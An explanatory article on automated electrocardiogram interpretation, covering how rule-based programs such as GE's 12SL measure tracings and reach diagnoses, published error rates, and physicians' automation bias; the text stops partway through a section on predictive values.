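# How incorrect computer readings of electrocardiograms influence physicians

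## The electrocardiogram, its printed computer reading and the physicians who check it

An electrocardiogram (ECG, also EKG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. Physicians order one when a patient has chest pain, faints or feels the heart racing, and often as a routine check before surgery. Most ECG machines now contain software that analyses the recording and prints a diagnosis beside it before a physician has read it. In *The Computerized ECG*, Smulyan (2018) put the number of these readings in the United States at more than 100 million a year.

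The physician who receives the printout is responsible for checking the computer reading against the tracing and correcting any errors. Researchers have measured how well physicians do this since the 1990s. Understanding their studies requires a little knowledge of ECGs and hospital routine.

### The tracing

A heartbeat begins as an electrical impulse in the sinus node, a patch of tissue in the right atrium. As the impulse spreads through the two atria, the heart's upper chambers, the tracing shows a low bump called the P wave. The impulse then reaches the ventricles, the large pumping chambers, and produces the QRS complex, a tall spike that lasts about 80 to 100 milliseconds in a healthy adult. The tracing is then flat while the ventricles are fully activated, a stretch called the ST segment. A broader hump, the T wave, follows as the ventricles recover for the next beat.

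The standard ECG displays this sequence in 12 leads. A lead is a voltage measured between different points on the body, so each lead shows the same heartbeat from a different direction. Ten electrodes are enough for all 12 leads, only eight of which are independent; the machine calculates the other four (Macfarlane and Kennedy, 2021, *Automated ECG Interpretation*). The different directions help locate damage. Leads V1 to V4, from electrodes across the chest, mostly reflect the front wall of the heart, while leads II, III and aVF mostly reflect its lower wall.

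In a normal rhythm, called sinus rhythm, a P wave comes before every QRS complex and the beats are almost evenly spaced. In atrial fibrillation, the electrical activity of the atria is chaotic. The P waves disappear, fine ripples called f-waves may replace them, and the gaps between QRS complexes follow no pattern. The diagnosis matters because many patients with atrial fibrillation need anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots and strokes but can cause bleeding. It can also be hard to make. Katoh, Yashima and colleagues (2021), in *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, describe cases in which the software overlooked very low f-waves or probably mistook large ones for P waves. In other patients, extra beats made a sinus rhythm irregular enough to be mistaken for atrial fibrillation.

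A heart attack, or myocardial infarction, usually results from a blockage in one of the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle. Classically, the ST segment rises above the baseline in the leads that face the injured wall, often with a matching dip in the opposite leads. If the rise reaches a set threshold in two neighbouring leads (for most leads, 1 millimetre on the paper, or 0.1 millivolt), physicians diagnose an ST-elevation myocardial infarction, or STEMI, and try to reopen the artery at once. Some blocked arteries never produce that much elevation, and some healthy people, many of them young, have raised ST segments all their lives, a harmless variant that cardiologists call early repolarization.

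### From the machine to the cardiologist

On paper the 12 leads usually appear in four columns of 2.5 seconds each, with one lead running along the bottom as a longer rhythm strip. The software has more to work with. One of its developers, interviewed in the Mayo Clinic podcast *Computerized ECG Interpretation Software*, pointed out that the computer analyses all the leads for the full 10 seconds. Its results go at the top of the page. An invented but typical example:

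```
58 years, male
Heart rate 74    PR 162 ms    QRS 92 ms    QT/QTc 388/431 ms

Normal sinus rhythm
Possible anterior infarct, age undetermined
Abnormal ECG


Unconfirmed
```

The second line gives the heart rate, followed by the times between particular points on the waves. The diagnostic statements are below it, and a conventional program selects them by applying written rules to these measurements. "Age undetermined" means that the software cannot date the suspected heart attack. The overall classification comes last, and "unconfirmed" means that no physician has reviewed the reading.

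Katoh and colleagues, a task force of Japanese cardiologists, collected more than 1,500 printouts they judged inappropriate. One came from a healthy 37-year-old man with no symptoms who had an ECG at a medical check-up for a job. The machine printed "acute myocardial infarction, anterior wall", probably because early repolarization had raised his ST segments slightly. Another came from a 71-year-old man at a check-up for local residents. His tracing clearly showed atrial fibrillation, but the machine printed "first degree atrio-ventricular block with sinus arrhythmia", a slight conduction delay with a mostly harmless irregularity, and he got an appointment for a year later.

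In a hospital, a technician or nurse attaches the electrodes, enters the patient's age and sex and makes the recording. The ordering physician, who is treating the patient, usually reads it first, with the computer's text already on the page. There may be little time, because guidelines recommend that staff record and interpret an ECG within 10 minutes of arrival when they suspect a heart attack, according to *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*. For ambulance patients, the European guidelines count the 10 minutes from the first medical contact. The first reader for these patients may be a crew member or a cardiologist who receives the ECG over a data link, as *Prehospital 12-Lead ECG Teletransmission in Acute Coronary Syndromes* describes.

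The computer's overall classification can also determine how urgently a clinician looks at an ECG. At the hospital studied in *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG in Emergency Department Triage*, the software classes about 60% of the ECGs that staff record at triage, the first sorting of patients, as "borderline" or "abnormal", and a clinician has to screen those immediately.

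A cardiologist, who often has not seen the patient, later overreads the ECG, confirming or changing the computer reading for the permanent record. Smulyan considers this review indispensable because physicians know the clinical context, which the computer lacks. However, it is mainly the ordering physician who knows that context. The overreading cardiologist is more skilled at interpreting ECGs but may know little about the patient beyond age and sex.

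The delay before overreading varies. At the hospital described in *Automatic triage of twelve-lead electrocardiograms using deep convolutional neural networks*, a cardiologist or cardiology resident overreads every ECG from other departments within 24 hours, or sooner if a colleague asks. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, accounts for this delay in its payment rules. Since 1996 it has normally paid for only one interpretation of an emergency-room ECG, and when two physicians bill for the same tracing, it pays for the interpretation that contributed to diagnosis and treatment. In the decision, republished by the American College of Emergency Physicians as *CMS Final Rule on X-Ray/EKG Interpretations*, officials contrast a reading made during treatment with one made "hours or days after the beneficiary is sent home". By the time a cardiologist corrects a false reading, the patient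 may already have had a drug or a procedure because of it. For many emergency patients, only the ordering physician checks the reading early enough to affect treatment.

### Where the software came from and why physicians want it

Two rival laboratories in Washington, DC, began computer reading of ECGs in the late 1950s. *The birth of computerized electrocardiography* (Rautaharju, 2007) recounts that Hubert Pipberger's group at the Veterans Administration used three special leads and statistical classification. Cesar Caceres's group at the National Institutes of Health used the ordinary 12 leads and cardiologists' usual criteria. Pipberger published a method for converting ECGs to digital form in 1960 and a pilot program for separating normal from abnormal tracings a year later. Neither group's program lasted. Cardiologists did not like Pipberger's probabilities or his unfamiliar leads, and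 Caceres's software analysed one lead at a time, which detects the waves poorly. Other programs reached hospitals in the 1970s. Around 1971 Glasgow Royal Infirmary ran a system that needed two technicians and a tape recorder, Macfarlane and Kennedy report, and the Mayo Clinic, with over 100,000 ECGs a year, trained technicians to check the computer's reports. In 1980 the American company Marquette introduced the first commercial program built into an ECG machine, according to *Artificial intelligence-based ECG analysis*. Early machines of this kind were about the size of a washing machine and took minutes to interpret an ECG, whereas an ordinary computer now processes about 50 a second.

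Physicians want the software because, Smulyan writes, it cuts their reading time and interprets most normal ECGs accurately. They also want it because skilled readers are scarce. American cardiology societies ask for 500 supervised readings in initial training and 100 a year to stay competent, as *Isolated T Wave Inversion in Lead aVL* notes, and most physicians outside cardiology read too few to keep up the skill. They also cannot call a cardiologist about every tracing. Software applies the same criteria at any hour, whereas a cardiologist who rereads an ECG weeks later will sometimes interpret it differently.

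The physicians who most need the computer reading are often the least able to check it. Schläpfer and Wellens (2017), in *Computer-interpreted electrocardiograms*, warn that inexperienced physicians who order electrocardiograms may accept the software's mistakes uncritically and expose patients to useless tests or dangerous treatment.

### Counting right and wrong readings

Studies of computer readings often use four measures, all calculated from one table of counts. Macfarlane and Kennedy give an example with 10,000 people, 500 of whom have some abnormality, and a program with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The counts are:

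| | Has the abnormality | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer reading positive | 400 | 1,900 | 2,300 |
| Computer reading negative | 100 | 7,600 | 7,700 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of affected people whom the program detects, here 400 of 500. Specificity is the share of unaffected people whom it correctly classifies as negative, here 7,600 of 9,500. A physician reading a printout needs to know how likely it is to be right, which the predictive values measure. The positive predictive value is the share of positive readings that are right, here 400 of 2,300, or 17.4%. The negative predictive value is the share of negative readings that are right, here 7,600 of 7,700, or 98.7%.

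So a program that is right about 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy can still be wrong in more than four of every five alarms, because the healthy far outnumber the sick. Predictive values depend on how common the abnormality is among the patients tested. If 2,500 of the 10,000 had it, the same program's positive predictive value would be 57%, and its negative predictive value would fall to 92%. Predictive values from a cardiology ward therefore do not apply to a health check, or vice versa.

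The table also depends on knowing who is really ill, which can be hard to establish for ECGs. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003), a review of studies back to 1966, found frequent errors by physicians of every specialty and by software, and substantial disagreement among cardiologists. A European project tested several programs on 1,220 patients, and the programs' scores depended on whether their readings were compared with the patients' clinical diagnoses or with the joint opinion of eight cardiologists. Macfarlane and Kennedy give the example of a patient whose heart muscle is thickened but whose ECG is practically normal. A program that prints "normal" for this patient would match the cardiologists' reading but miss the disease.

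### Automation bias

Psychologists who study pilots and control-room operators use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a false suggestion, such as sending the healthy man of 37 for emergency heart treatment. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it. Overlooking the atrial fibrillation of the man of 71 because the printout did not mention it would be an omission error, and writing down the slight conduction delay would be a commission error. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says the bias is reportedly strongest when a machine labels a case normal.

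A flight-simulation experiment shows how researchers can distinguish the bias from ordinary carelessness. For *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students respond to 100 events on a screen of gauges and maps. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aid also gave six false instructions, and its users followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. On average, the students rated the aid as less reliable than it was, so blind faith in it does not explain their errors. Over all 100 events, however, students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

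The same pattern appears in medical tasks. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 senior medical students sets of simulated prescriptions, each containing one dangerous order. The students missed the dangerous order in 49% of cases without computer alerts and in 8% with correct alerts. When the system failed to flag the dangerous order and warned about a safe drug instead, they missed the danger in 78% of cases and withheld the safe drug in 64%. A drug reference with the correct information was available throughout. Earlier research cited by Lyell and colleagues found that some people who make such errors never consult the evidence, while others look at it and still follow the machine.

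A physician who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the computer might have made the same error without it. Early repolarization resembles a heart attack to both software and inexperienced readers, so each can make the mistake independently. *Augmentation or erosion* summarises a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists rated 82% of images correctly when a supposed AI suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. That comparison does not show how they would have rated the same images with no suggestion. Skitka's comparison includes this baseline, because one group worked without the aid. An equivalent test for ECGs would have physicians read the same tracings with and without the computer's text, and would count both the errors the text prevents and those it adds.

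## How a rule-based program turns a tracing into a diagnosis

Manufacturers of conventional, rule-based programs do not publish many details of their measurements and rules. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019) gives an unusually full account of version 23 of its 12SL program. The 12SL criteria use a table of numbers, not the signal itself, so one wrong number can produce a wrong statement on a tracing that looks clear to a physician.

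### Recording and cleaning the signal

The machine converts the voltage in each lead into a series of numbers. 12SL analyses at least 500 samples a second. The DXL program from Philips (2019) starts with 8,000 samples a second and reduces them to 1,000 for analysis.

The electrodes also pick up signals that do not come from the heart. Mains electricity adds a steady hum, breathing and loose electrodes make the baseline drift, and tense muscles add a fast jitter. Filters remove most of this, but they can also distort the heartbeat. A simple filter against drift overshoots after a tall QRS complex and shifts the following ST segment, sometimes enough to look like a heart attack. 12SL avoids this by running the filter forwards and then backwards over the 10-second recording, which balances the distortion on either side of the QRS complex. Many machines could not do this for a continuous rhythm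 strip. GE Healthcare cites an emergency-department study in which the simple filter altered 93% of rhythm strips in ways a reader could mistake for an actual or threatened heart attack.

Muscle jitter is harder to remove because the QRS complex also contains high frequencies. Many users print their ECGs with a filter that removes frequencies above 40 cycles a second, but 12SL always analyses frequencies up to 150, regardless of that setting. The physician may therefore see a cleaner tracing than the one the program measured.

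GE's machines grade signal quality green, yellow or red while the technician is recording. The warnings appear on the screen but never in the printed reading. In a test on 120,698 ECGs, the program and the physician disagreed about the main rhythm in 3.9% of green tracings, 7.4% of yellow ones and 12.1% of red ones. Because 95% of the tracings were green, about nine in ten disagreements arose on good recordings. More careful recording would therefore prevent only a small part of them.

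Swapped electrodes are a different problem, because the signal is clean but comes from the wrong place. Lead I is the voltage between the two arms, so swapping the arm electrodes turns its tracing upside down. 12SL prints a warning when the P wave and the QRS complex both point in an abnormal direction, and Philips (2022) advertises software that recognises 19 possible swaps. Mistakes in placing the chest electrodes are less obvious. According to GE Healthcare, swapped chest electrodes are a common cause of false readings of a heart attack in the front wall and the septum, the wall between the ventricles. Moving a chest electrode by more than 2 centimetres is enough to change the shape of the waves.

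### Finding and measuring the beats

12SL next looks for the QRS complexes. It removes any pacemaker spikes, filters the signal to favour the frequencies typical of a QRS complex, and adds up the results from all 12 leads. When the sum crosses a threshold, the program counts a beat. It then raises the threshold for 200 milliseconds so that it does not count the T wave as another beat. The program uses the shape of the first beat as a template and groups later beats that match it. A beat with a different shape starts a new group.

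An error at this stage can affect every later step. McLaren (2022), an emergency physician who has published a series of worked cases, warns that software can count unusually tall T waves as extra beats and so report twice the true heart rate. Pacemaker pulses can also cause errors. They used to be so large that a program could mistake them for QRS complexes, but modern pulses are often too small to see on an ordinary ECG. Some GE machines search for them on a separate channel at 75,000 samples a second. 12SL does not test for a heart attack when a pacemaker is driving the ventricles, but if it misses the pulses, it may apply those tests to beats that the pacemaker has distorted. Katoh and colleagues list missed pacemaker pulses among the main causes of wrong readings.

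The program then builds one representative beat for each lead. It lines up the beats of the chosen group and takes the median voltage at each instant, because a single disturbed beat hardly affects the median. In the guide's example, the voltages 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100 have a median of 10 but an average of 26. Any group with at least three beats can qualify, even if it isn't the largest, and 12SL gives priority to the one whose impulse starts highest in the heart's conduction system.

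The program can now mark where each wave starts and ends. It first finds the start of the QRS complex, where the slope changes most abruptly, then its end, then the end of the T wave, and finally looks for a P wave. A wave starts at its earliest deflection in any lead and ends at its latest. These marks give the intervals, such as the PR interval, which runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. The program also measures the height and width of every wave in every lead, and the level of the ST segment at three points.

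Programs have trouble locating the start or end of a wave that slopes gently. Katoh and colleagues found frequent errors at the start of the P wave and the end of the T wave. Such errors can distort the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave and which physicians correct for heart rate. McLaren describes an 80-year-old patient who had two ECGs 30 seconds apart. The computer gave a corrected QT of 616 milliseconds on one, long enough to call for immediate treatment against a dangerous rhythm, and 493 on the other. The software erred because the patient had a prominent U wave, a small bump that sometimes follows the T wave. McLaren put the true value below 500.

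12SL searches for P waves separately because they are small and can be hidden inside other waves. It selects two leads, subtracts the representative QRS complex and T wave from every beat, and looks for atrial activity in what remains. It scores each candidate by how closely it resembles the others, discards unlikely ones, and searches again with a lower threshold where a P wave seems to be missing. Even so, Katoh and colleagues identify P-wave recognition as a primary influence on accuracy and note that experts sometimes find it difficult too.

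### How irregular beats become "atrial fibrillation"

12SL chooses the rhythm before it considers the shape of the waves. It tests for a pacemaker rhythm, atrial flutter (a fast but regular circuit in the atria), rhythms that start in an unusual part of the atria, sinus rhythm, and junctional rhythm, which starts between the atria and the ventricles. If none of these fits, it tests for atrial fibrillation. The main test has two requirements:

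- The intervals between beats are irregular. The range of the intervals must exceed 15% of their average, and they must not form an organised pattern.
- The program has detected no regular atrial rhythm.

An atrial rate above 400 a minute also qualifies.

Two invented patients each have 12 beats on their tracings. One has atrial fibrillation. The other has sinus rhythm with two premature atrial beats. These early beats start in the atria, and they are very common and often harmless.

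| | Atrial fibrillation | Sinus rhythm with two early beats |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (ms) | 620, 910, 740, 1080, 560, 830, 690, 950, 720, 880, 640 | 800, 800, 520, 960, 800, 800, 800, 800, 520, 960, 800 |
| Average (ms) | 784 | 778 |
| Longest minus shortest (ms) | 520 | 440 |
| Share of average | 66% | 57% |

In the first patient, the program finds no pacemaker spikes and no flutter. No P wave comes at a fixed distance before the QRS complexes, which excludes sinus rhythm. A junctional rhythm without P waves requires the range of the intervals between beats to be below 10% of their average, and here it is 66%. That leaves atrial fibrillation. Because the intervals are so uneven and form no pattern, and there is no regular atrial rhythm, the program prints "atrial fibrillation", which is correct.

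The second patient also far exceeds the 15% limit. A single early beat would have been enough, because the range depends only on the longest and shortest intervals. Normally the program detects this patient's P waves, classifies the tracing as sinus rhythm, and reports "sinus rhythm with occasional premature atrial complexes". If the P waves are too small to detect, or noise hides them, the tracing fails the test for sinus rhythm and moves down the list. Unless the program then finds some organised pattern in the intervals, this patient gets the same diagnosis as the first. The main test requires only that the program has failed to find a regular atrial rhythm, whether the rhythm is absent or the program missed it. The program does not have to find the ripples of fibrillation.

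Misreadings from clinical practice fit this account. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) had experts re-read ECGs from Swedish health centres that used a different program, from the University of Glasgow. Of 62 tracings that the program had wrongly labelled atrial fibrillation, 33 showed sinus rhythm with premature atrial beats, and only two showed undisturbed sinus rhythm. On one tracing, a short run of early beats made the rhythm irregular, but small P waves were visible before most QRS complexes, especially in lead V1. Another patient had a slow sinus rhythm, a very long PR interval and one early beat from the ventricles.

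False flutter readings had a different pattern. In 12 of 27, the patient had sinus rhythm. One of these false readings came from movement of the left leg, which produced waves that the software misclassified as flutter. A careful reader could have caught the error by checking lead I, which does not record from the leg and showed no such waves.

### Cut-offs and qualifiers

Replacing the 15% limit with a better one would not solve the problem. A limit of 60% would separate the two patients in the table, but atrial fibrillation does not always make the intervals so uneven. Some of the patients with low f-waves whom Katoh and colleagues describe also had fairly even intervals. The machine printed "normal sinus rhythm", and their fibrillation went untreated for years. Raising the limit would miss more patients like these, while lowering it would put more people with early beats at risk of a false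 diagnosis. Only an additional or better measurement, such as more reliable detection of P waves, can reduce both errors at once.

Manufacturers have to choose between missing more disease and producing more false alarms. Katoh and colleagues suggest that manufacturers sometimes set broad criteria for fear of missing something serious. GE Healthcare acknowledges that its 12SL program "tends to overcall" and presents this as convenient because the physician who edits the report can mostly delete or modify statements. This suits a cardiologist reviewing the report better than the ordering physician, who sees it unedited.

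The software can also soften a statement. For example, its rules for an old heart attack in the front wall rely partly on the Q wave, a dip at the start of the QRS complex that may be wide where muscle has died. In lead V3, a sufficiently deep Q wave wider than 30 milliseconds is enough for "cannot rule out anterior infarct". Above 35 milliseconds the wording can become "possible anterior infarct", and above 40 the program can drop the qualifier. Other combinations of measurements lead to the same statements. At 500 samples a second, these cut-offs are only two or three samples apart. "Possible" therefore indicates which cut-off a measurement has passed, not how likely the heart attack is.

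After choosing its statements, 12SL classifies the whole ECG as normal, otherwise normal, borderline or abnormal, based on the most severe statement. A slow sinus rhythm with an early beat from the ventricles as every second beat counts as "otherwise normal", while right axis deviation, an unusual overall direction of the electrical activity, makes an ECG "abnormal". On some machines, a hospital can switch on a screening mode, off by default, that hides many of the weaker statements, including right axis deviation and most that begin with "possible" or "cannot rule out". An ECG whose only abnormality was right axis deviation then becomes a "normal ECG". Where staff use the overall class to decide whether a clinician needs to look at an ECG immediately, this setting changes how many tracings they have to show.

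Cut-offs also make readings unstable. GE Healthcare says it is "not unusual" for one ECG to narrowly meet a criterion and the patient's next one to narrowly miss it, although the waves have not changed significantly. The second printout then lacks a diagnosis the first had, and may have a different overall class. A physician comparing the two could easily conclude that the patient's heart had changed.

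### Why two programs can disagree

Two programs may measure the same signal differently. For example, 12SL takes a median of the beats, while Philips describes an average, and the Philips program can leave out a lead that varies too much. These differences are usually small, but a few milliseconds can move a Q wave across a cut-off.

The formulas also differ, and even two copies of one program can disagree if their settings are different. 12SL supports three formulas for the corrected QT interval, and some machines let the hospital choose. For a patient with a heart rate of 90 and a measured QT of 380 milliseconds, Bazett's formula, which divides the QT by the square root of the interval between beats in seconds, gives 465. Fridericia's formula uses the cube root and gives 435. With a cut-off of 450, the first result would be prolonged and the second normal.

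Physicians often cannot inspect the criteria a program uses. Lindow and colleagues knew of no publication that described in detail how a program detects atrial fibrillation on a standard ECG, though GE Healthcare had published an outline of its own rule earlier that year. They had to infer what the Glasgow software was probably doing. Katoh and colleagues could seldom explain measurement errors because manufacturers did not disclose the details. This makes it risky to apply findings about one program to another, or to a later version of the same one.

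### What the program lacks

A conventional program normally selects its statements using only the signal and the patient's age and sex. If nobody enters an age, 12SL treats the patient as an adult. It has no information about whether the patient has crushing chest pain or has come for a routine check.

A rule-based program also does not usually combine its findings into an explanation. McLaren gives the example of a dangerously high potassium level, which can lengthen the PR interval, widen the QRS complex and sharpen the T waves. The printout might read "first degree AV block" and "non-specific intraventricular delay". Both describe the tracing correctly, but neither would lead an inexperienced physician to suspect high potassium. In another of his cases, a previously healthy patient of 30 had fainted and was short of breath. The software correctly reported a fast sinus rhythm and T-wave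 abnormalities. McLaren recognised the combination as a sign of strain on the right side of the heart, and a scan showed a large clot in the arteries of the lungs.

Earlier tracings would help with many doubtful readings. A raised ST segment is less alarming if it looked the same five years ago. 12SL can be paired with a program that compares tracings, but that program runs on the hospital's central storage system after the ECG arrives there, so the first page at the bedside does not include the comparison.

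The program also prints little about how uncertain its readings are. GE Healthcare offers an optional tool that indicates the probability of an acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or a threatened one, in adults with suggestive symptoms. Ordinary statements don't include a probability, though those about old heart attacks have graded wordings. 12SL has only one statement for atrial fibrillation, although it gives every atrial wave a confidence score during the analysis. It prints "atrial fibrillation" for a patient with unmistakable fibrillation and also for one whose intervals barely exceed the limit and whose P waves were too faint to detect.

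## How often the printed reading is wrong

Published error rates for computer readings range from about 10% to 40%. Some programs are more accurate than others, but much of the variation comes from which patients researchers chose, how they defined an error and how they determined the correct reading.

### Programs against cardiologists

*The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (Willems, Abreulima and colleagues, 1991) reports on the European project, which compared nine programs with eight cardiologists on the ECGs of 1,220 patients. Doctors had established every diagnosis without the ECG, from the history, the examination and other tests. The sample included 382 controls, and the other patients had had a heart attack, had thickened ventricles, or both. The median program classified 69.7% of the cases correctly, and the median cardiologist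 76.3%.

| | Median program | Median cardiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Controls correctly classified | 91.3% | 96.0% |
| Heart attack in the front wall detected | 77.1% | 84.9% |
| Heart attack in the lower wall detected | 58.8% | 71.7% |
| Thickened left ventricle detected | 56.6% | 63.9% |
| Thickened right ventricle detected | 31.8% | 46.6% |

The best programs nearly matched the best cardiologists. The low figures partly reflect the limits of the ECG itself, since the median cardiologist also missed more than half of the thickened right ventricles. The study is a poor guide to how often an everyday printout is wrong, because more than two-thirds of the people in the sample were ill, each with one of a few diseases, and the comparison did not cover rhythm, which accounts for many of the errors in ordinary practice.

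### Ordinary hospital ECGs

Later studies used unselected ECGs. Poon, Okin and Kligfield (2005), in *Diagnostic performance of a computer-based ECG rhythm algorithm*, checked the rhythm statements on 4,297 consecutive recordings at a New York hospital that used GE's software. Cardiologists had to revise the statements on 13.2% of the recordings. The software got the rhythm wrong in 258 of the 343 patients with pacemakers, according to the hospital (NewYork-Presbyterian, 2005), and these patients accounted for nearly half of the errors. Among the other patients, the revision rate was 7.8%, with revisions divided about equally between the main rhythm and extra beats.

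The true error rate may have been higher. A second cardiologist reviewed only the ECGs on which the first had disagreed with the computer, so any computer error the first cardiologist accepted was counted as a correct reading. The study also covered only the rhythm reading, not the rest of the printout.

Guglin and Thatai (2006) counted other kinds of error too and still found only 206 wrong readings among 2,072 (9.9%), according to *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert et al., 2025). Most of the errors concerned rhythm, conduction or pacemakers.

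A high overall score can hide poor performance on abnormal rhythms. In Shah and Rubin (2007), *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm*, the software gave the right rhythm on 88.0% of 2,112 randomly selected ECGs, as judged by two expert readers. But 1,753 of the ECGs showed sinus rhythm, so a program that printed "sinus rhythm" every time would have scored 83.0%. The software was right on 95.0% of the sinus rhythms but only 53.5% of the others, and it labelled about a third of those others as sinus rhythm. Shah and Rubin report a sensitivity of 72% for non-sinus rhythms, apparently using a more lenient count than the 53.5%. The positive predictive value was 59.3%, so about four in ten printed statements of an abnormal rhythm were wrong. More than half of the ECGs with a misread rhythm also had another major error.

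These studies of hospital ECGs each tested one program. De Bie, Martignani and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs in identifying arrhythmia*, compared seven commercial programs on the same 2,123 ECGs, most of them consecutive recordings from hospitals and acute-care centres. Manufacturers do not release their programs for such tests, so the team converted the stored ECGs back into voltages and fed them into seven ECG machines. On 346 ECGs, about one in six, at least one program's reading differed from the others, and cardiologists decided which readings were correct.

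The programs reported an abnormal rhythm in 2.1% to 5.5% of patients who were in sinus rhythm, and missed 7.5% to 12.0% of abnormal rhythms. They missed 30.5% to 55.9% of the rarer rhythms, meaning everything except sinus rhythm, atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter. One program had the highest rates of both false alarms and misses, which implies that about a third of the abnormal rhythms it reported in this sample were false.

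These results probably overstate the programs' accuracy slightly. The team excluded patients with pacemakers. It also recorded each ECG three times on every machine and kept the most representative or the least pathological reading, while a physician gets whichever one the machine prints. The lead author worked for one of the manufacturers, and the paper identifies the programs only by letters.

### The 2025 study and its 39%

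The highest recent figure comes from Poland. Kraik and colleagues recorded ECGs from 526 adults with various cardiovascular complaints, all on one model of machine. Specially trained medical students read the tracings, and two cardiologists then checked them without seeing the computer's text. The abstract gives an error rate of about 39% but also mentions 193 misread ECGs, which would be 37%. The full text explains the difference. The computer misread 208 ECGs (39.5%), and the researchers specified the type of error for 193 of them. (The 208 wrong and 319 right readings add up to 527, one more than the number of patients.)

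Of the 193 readings, 112 missed an abnormality and 111 reported one that was not there, so at least 30 did both. The errors fell into these groups:

| | Falsely reported | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of poor blood supply or a heart attack | 31 | 43 |
| Conduction disturbances | 42 | 28 |
| Rhythm disturbances | 41 | 33 |
| Enlarged or thickened chambers | 4 | 18 |
| Other | 4 | 3 |

The paper's percentages for these groups are shares of the 193 wrong readings, which makes them easy to misread. At one point the paper mistakenly reports false signs of poor blood supply in 16% of patients. The correct figure is 6%, or 31 of the 526 patients.

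One of the misread ECGs came from a 57-year-old man with premature beats from the ventricles. The computer reported these beats correctly but labeled the normal pause after them as second-degree heart block, in which some impulses from the atria fail to reach the ventricles. The reading counted as wrong even though part of it was correct and useful.

### What counts as an error

Counting every faulty statement gives a much higher error rate than counting only serious mistakes. *An artificial intelligence–enabled ECG algorithm for comprehensive ECG interpretation* (Kashou, Mulpuru and colleagues, 2021) shows the difference on a single set of 500 random ECGs from the Mayo Clinic. Three heart-rhythm specialists graded the readings without knowing who or what had produced them. A reading was "ideal" if nothing needed changing, "acceptable" if it needed only minor changes, and "unacceptable" if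 it contained errors that required revision. For example, calling a clearly enlarged atrium "borderline" was acceptable, but "bundle branch block" was unacceptable for a patient with right bundle branch block because it did not name the side.

On average, the specialists graded 63.9% of GE's computer readings as ideal, 22.7% as acceptable and 13.5% as unacceptable. The error rate is therefore about 36% if every reading graded below ideal counts as an error, and 13.5% if only the unacceptable ones do. The 36% figure is close to the Polish result and the 13.5% figure to Poon's, although the three studies used different patients and did not all judge the same parts of the printout.

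The specialists applied the same grades to the final reports that Mayo cardiologists had signed. They found 6.0% of these unacceptable and would have changed something in about a quarter. Counting every such change as an error therefore makes cardiologists look unreliable too. Some of the disagreement is a matter of taste, and some arose because the specialists lacked clinical information that the Mayo cardiologists had. The study may also have missed some errors. When the computer, the cardiologist and a new deep-learning model produced identical readings, as they did on 205 of the 500 ECGs, the researchers counted those readings as ideal without asking the specialists.

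Hospital records allow much larger counts but a cruder definition of error. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025) found in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* that physicians had changed the text of 31.3% of 159,630 reports. Physicians may have reworded some correct readings and left some incorrect ones unchanged.

The strictest definition would count a reading as wrong only if it harmed the patient. The 2003 review *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* found that misread ECGs infrequently led to bad outcomes. That finding covers errors by physicians as well as computers, and many computer errors never affect the patient because someone corrects them.

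### Another reader's opinion or the patient's illness

Most of these studies treat an expert's reading as the truth, but experts often disagree. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, three physicians gave the same first interpretation for only 222 of 310 ECGs. Kashou's three specialists rejected 9.4%, 14.4% and 16.6% of the same set of computer readings. When De Bie and colleagues asked three experienced cardiologists which ECGs needed a clinician's immediate attention, one picked about twice as many as another in the same department. The median cardiologist in the European project gave the same answer about 82% of the time when rereading an ECG.

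An error rate measured against one reader counts some cases as errors even though the computer was right or the tracing was ambiguous. Researchers usually address this by having several readers vote on or discuss each case. *Validation of an automated artificial intelligence system for 12‑lead ECG interpretation* (Herman, Demolder and colleagues, 2024) instead excluded every ECG on which its two cardiologists disagreed. This gives a cleaner standard but also removes many of the tracings that physicians would find hardest, so it probably makes any program look better than it would in practice.

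Some diagnoses can be checked independently of the ECG. For example, an examination of the coronary arteries can show a blockage. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”* describes 42 patients who had a proven heart attack caused by such a blockage and at least one earlier ECG that conventional software had labeled normal. GE Healthcare's validation document for the *Marquette™ 12SL™ ECG Analysis Program* reports the program's accuracy for old heart attacks against both catheterization and cardiologists' opinion.

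The right standard depends on the question. A physician who wants to know whether a patient is ill needs to know how often the program's readings match patients' actual diagnoses. Researchers who want to know whether the program reads tracings as well as a cardiologist need to compare its readings with a cardiologist's. For rhythm, they have little choice but to use a human reading, because the accepted test for atrial fibrillation is the 12-lead ECG itself, which someone has to read.

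### The same program on a ward and in a screening clinic

The patients matter as much as the standard. In Poon's study the software missed 9.2% of atrial fibrillation and falsely reported it in 1.1% of other rhythms, which gives a sensitivity of 90.8% and a specificity of 98.9%. If *p* is the prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, then:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

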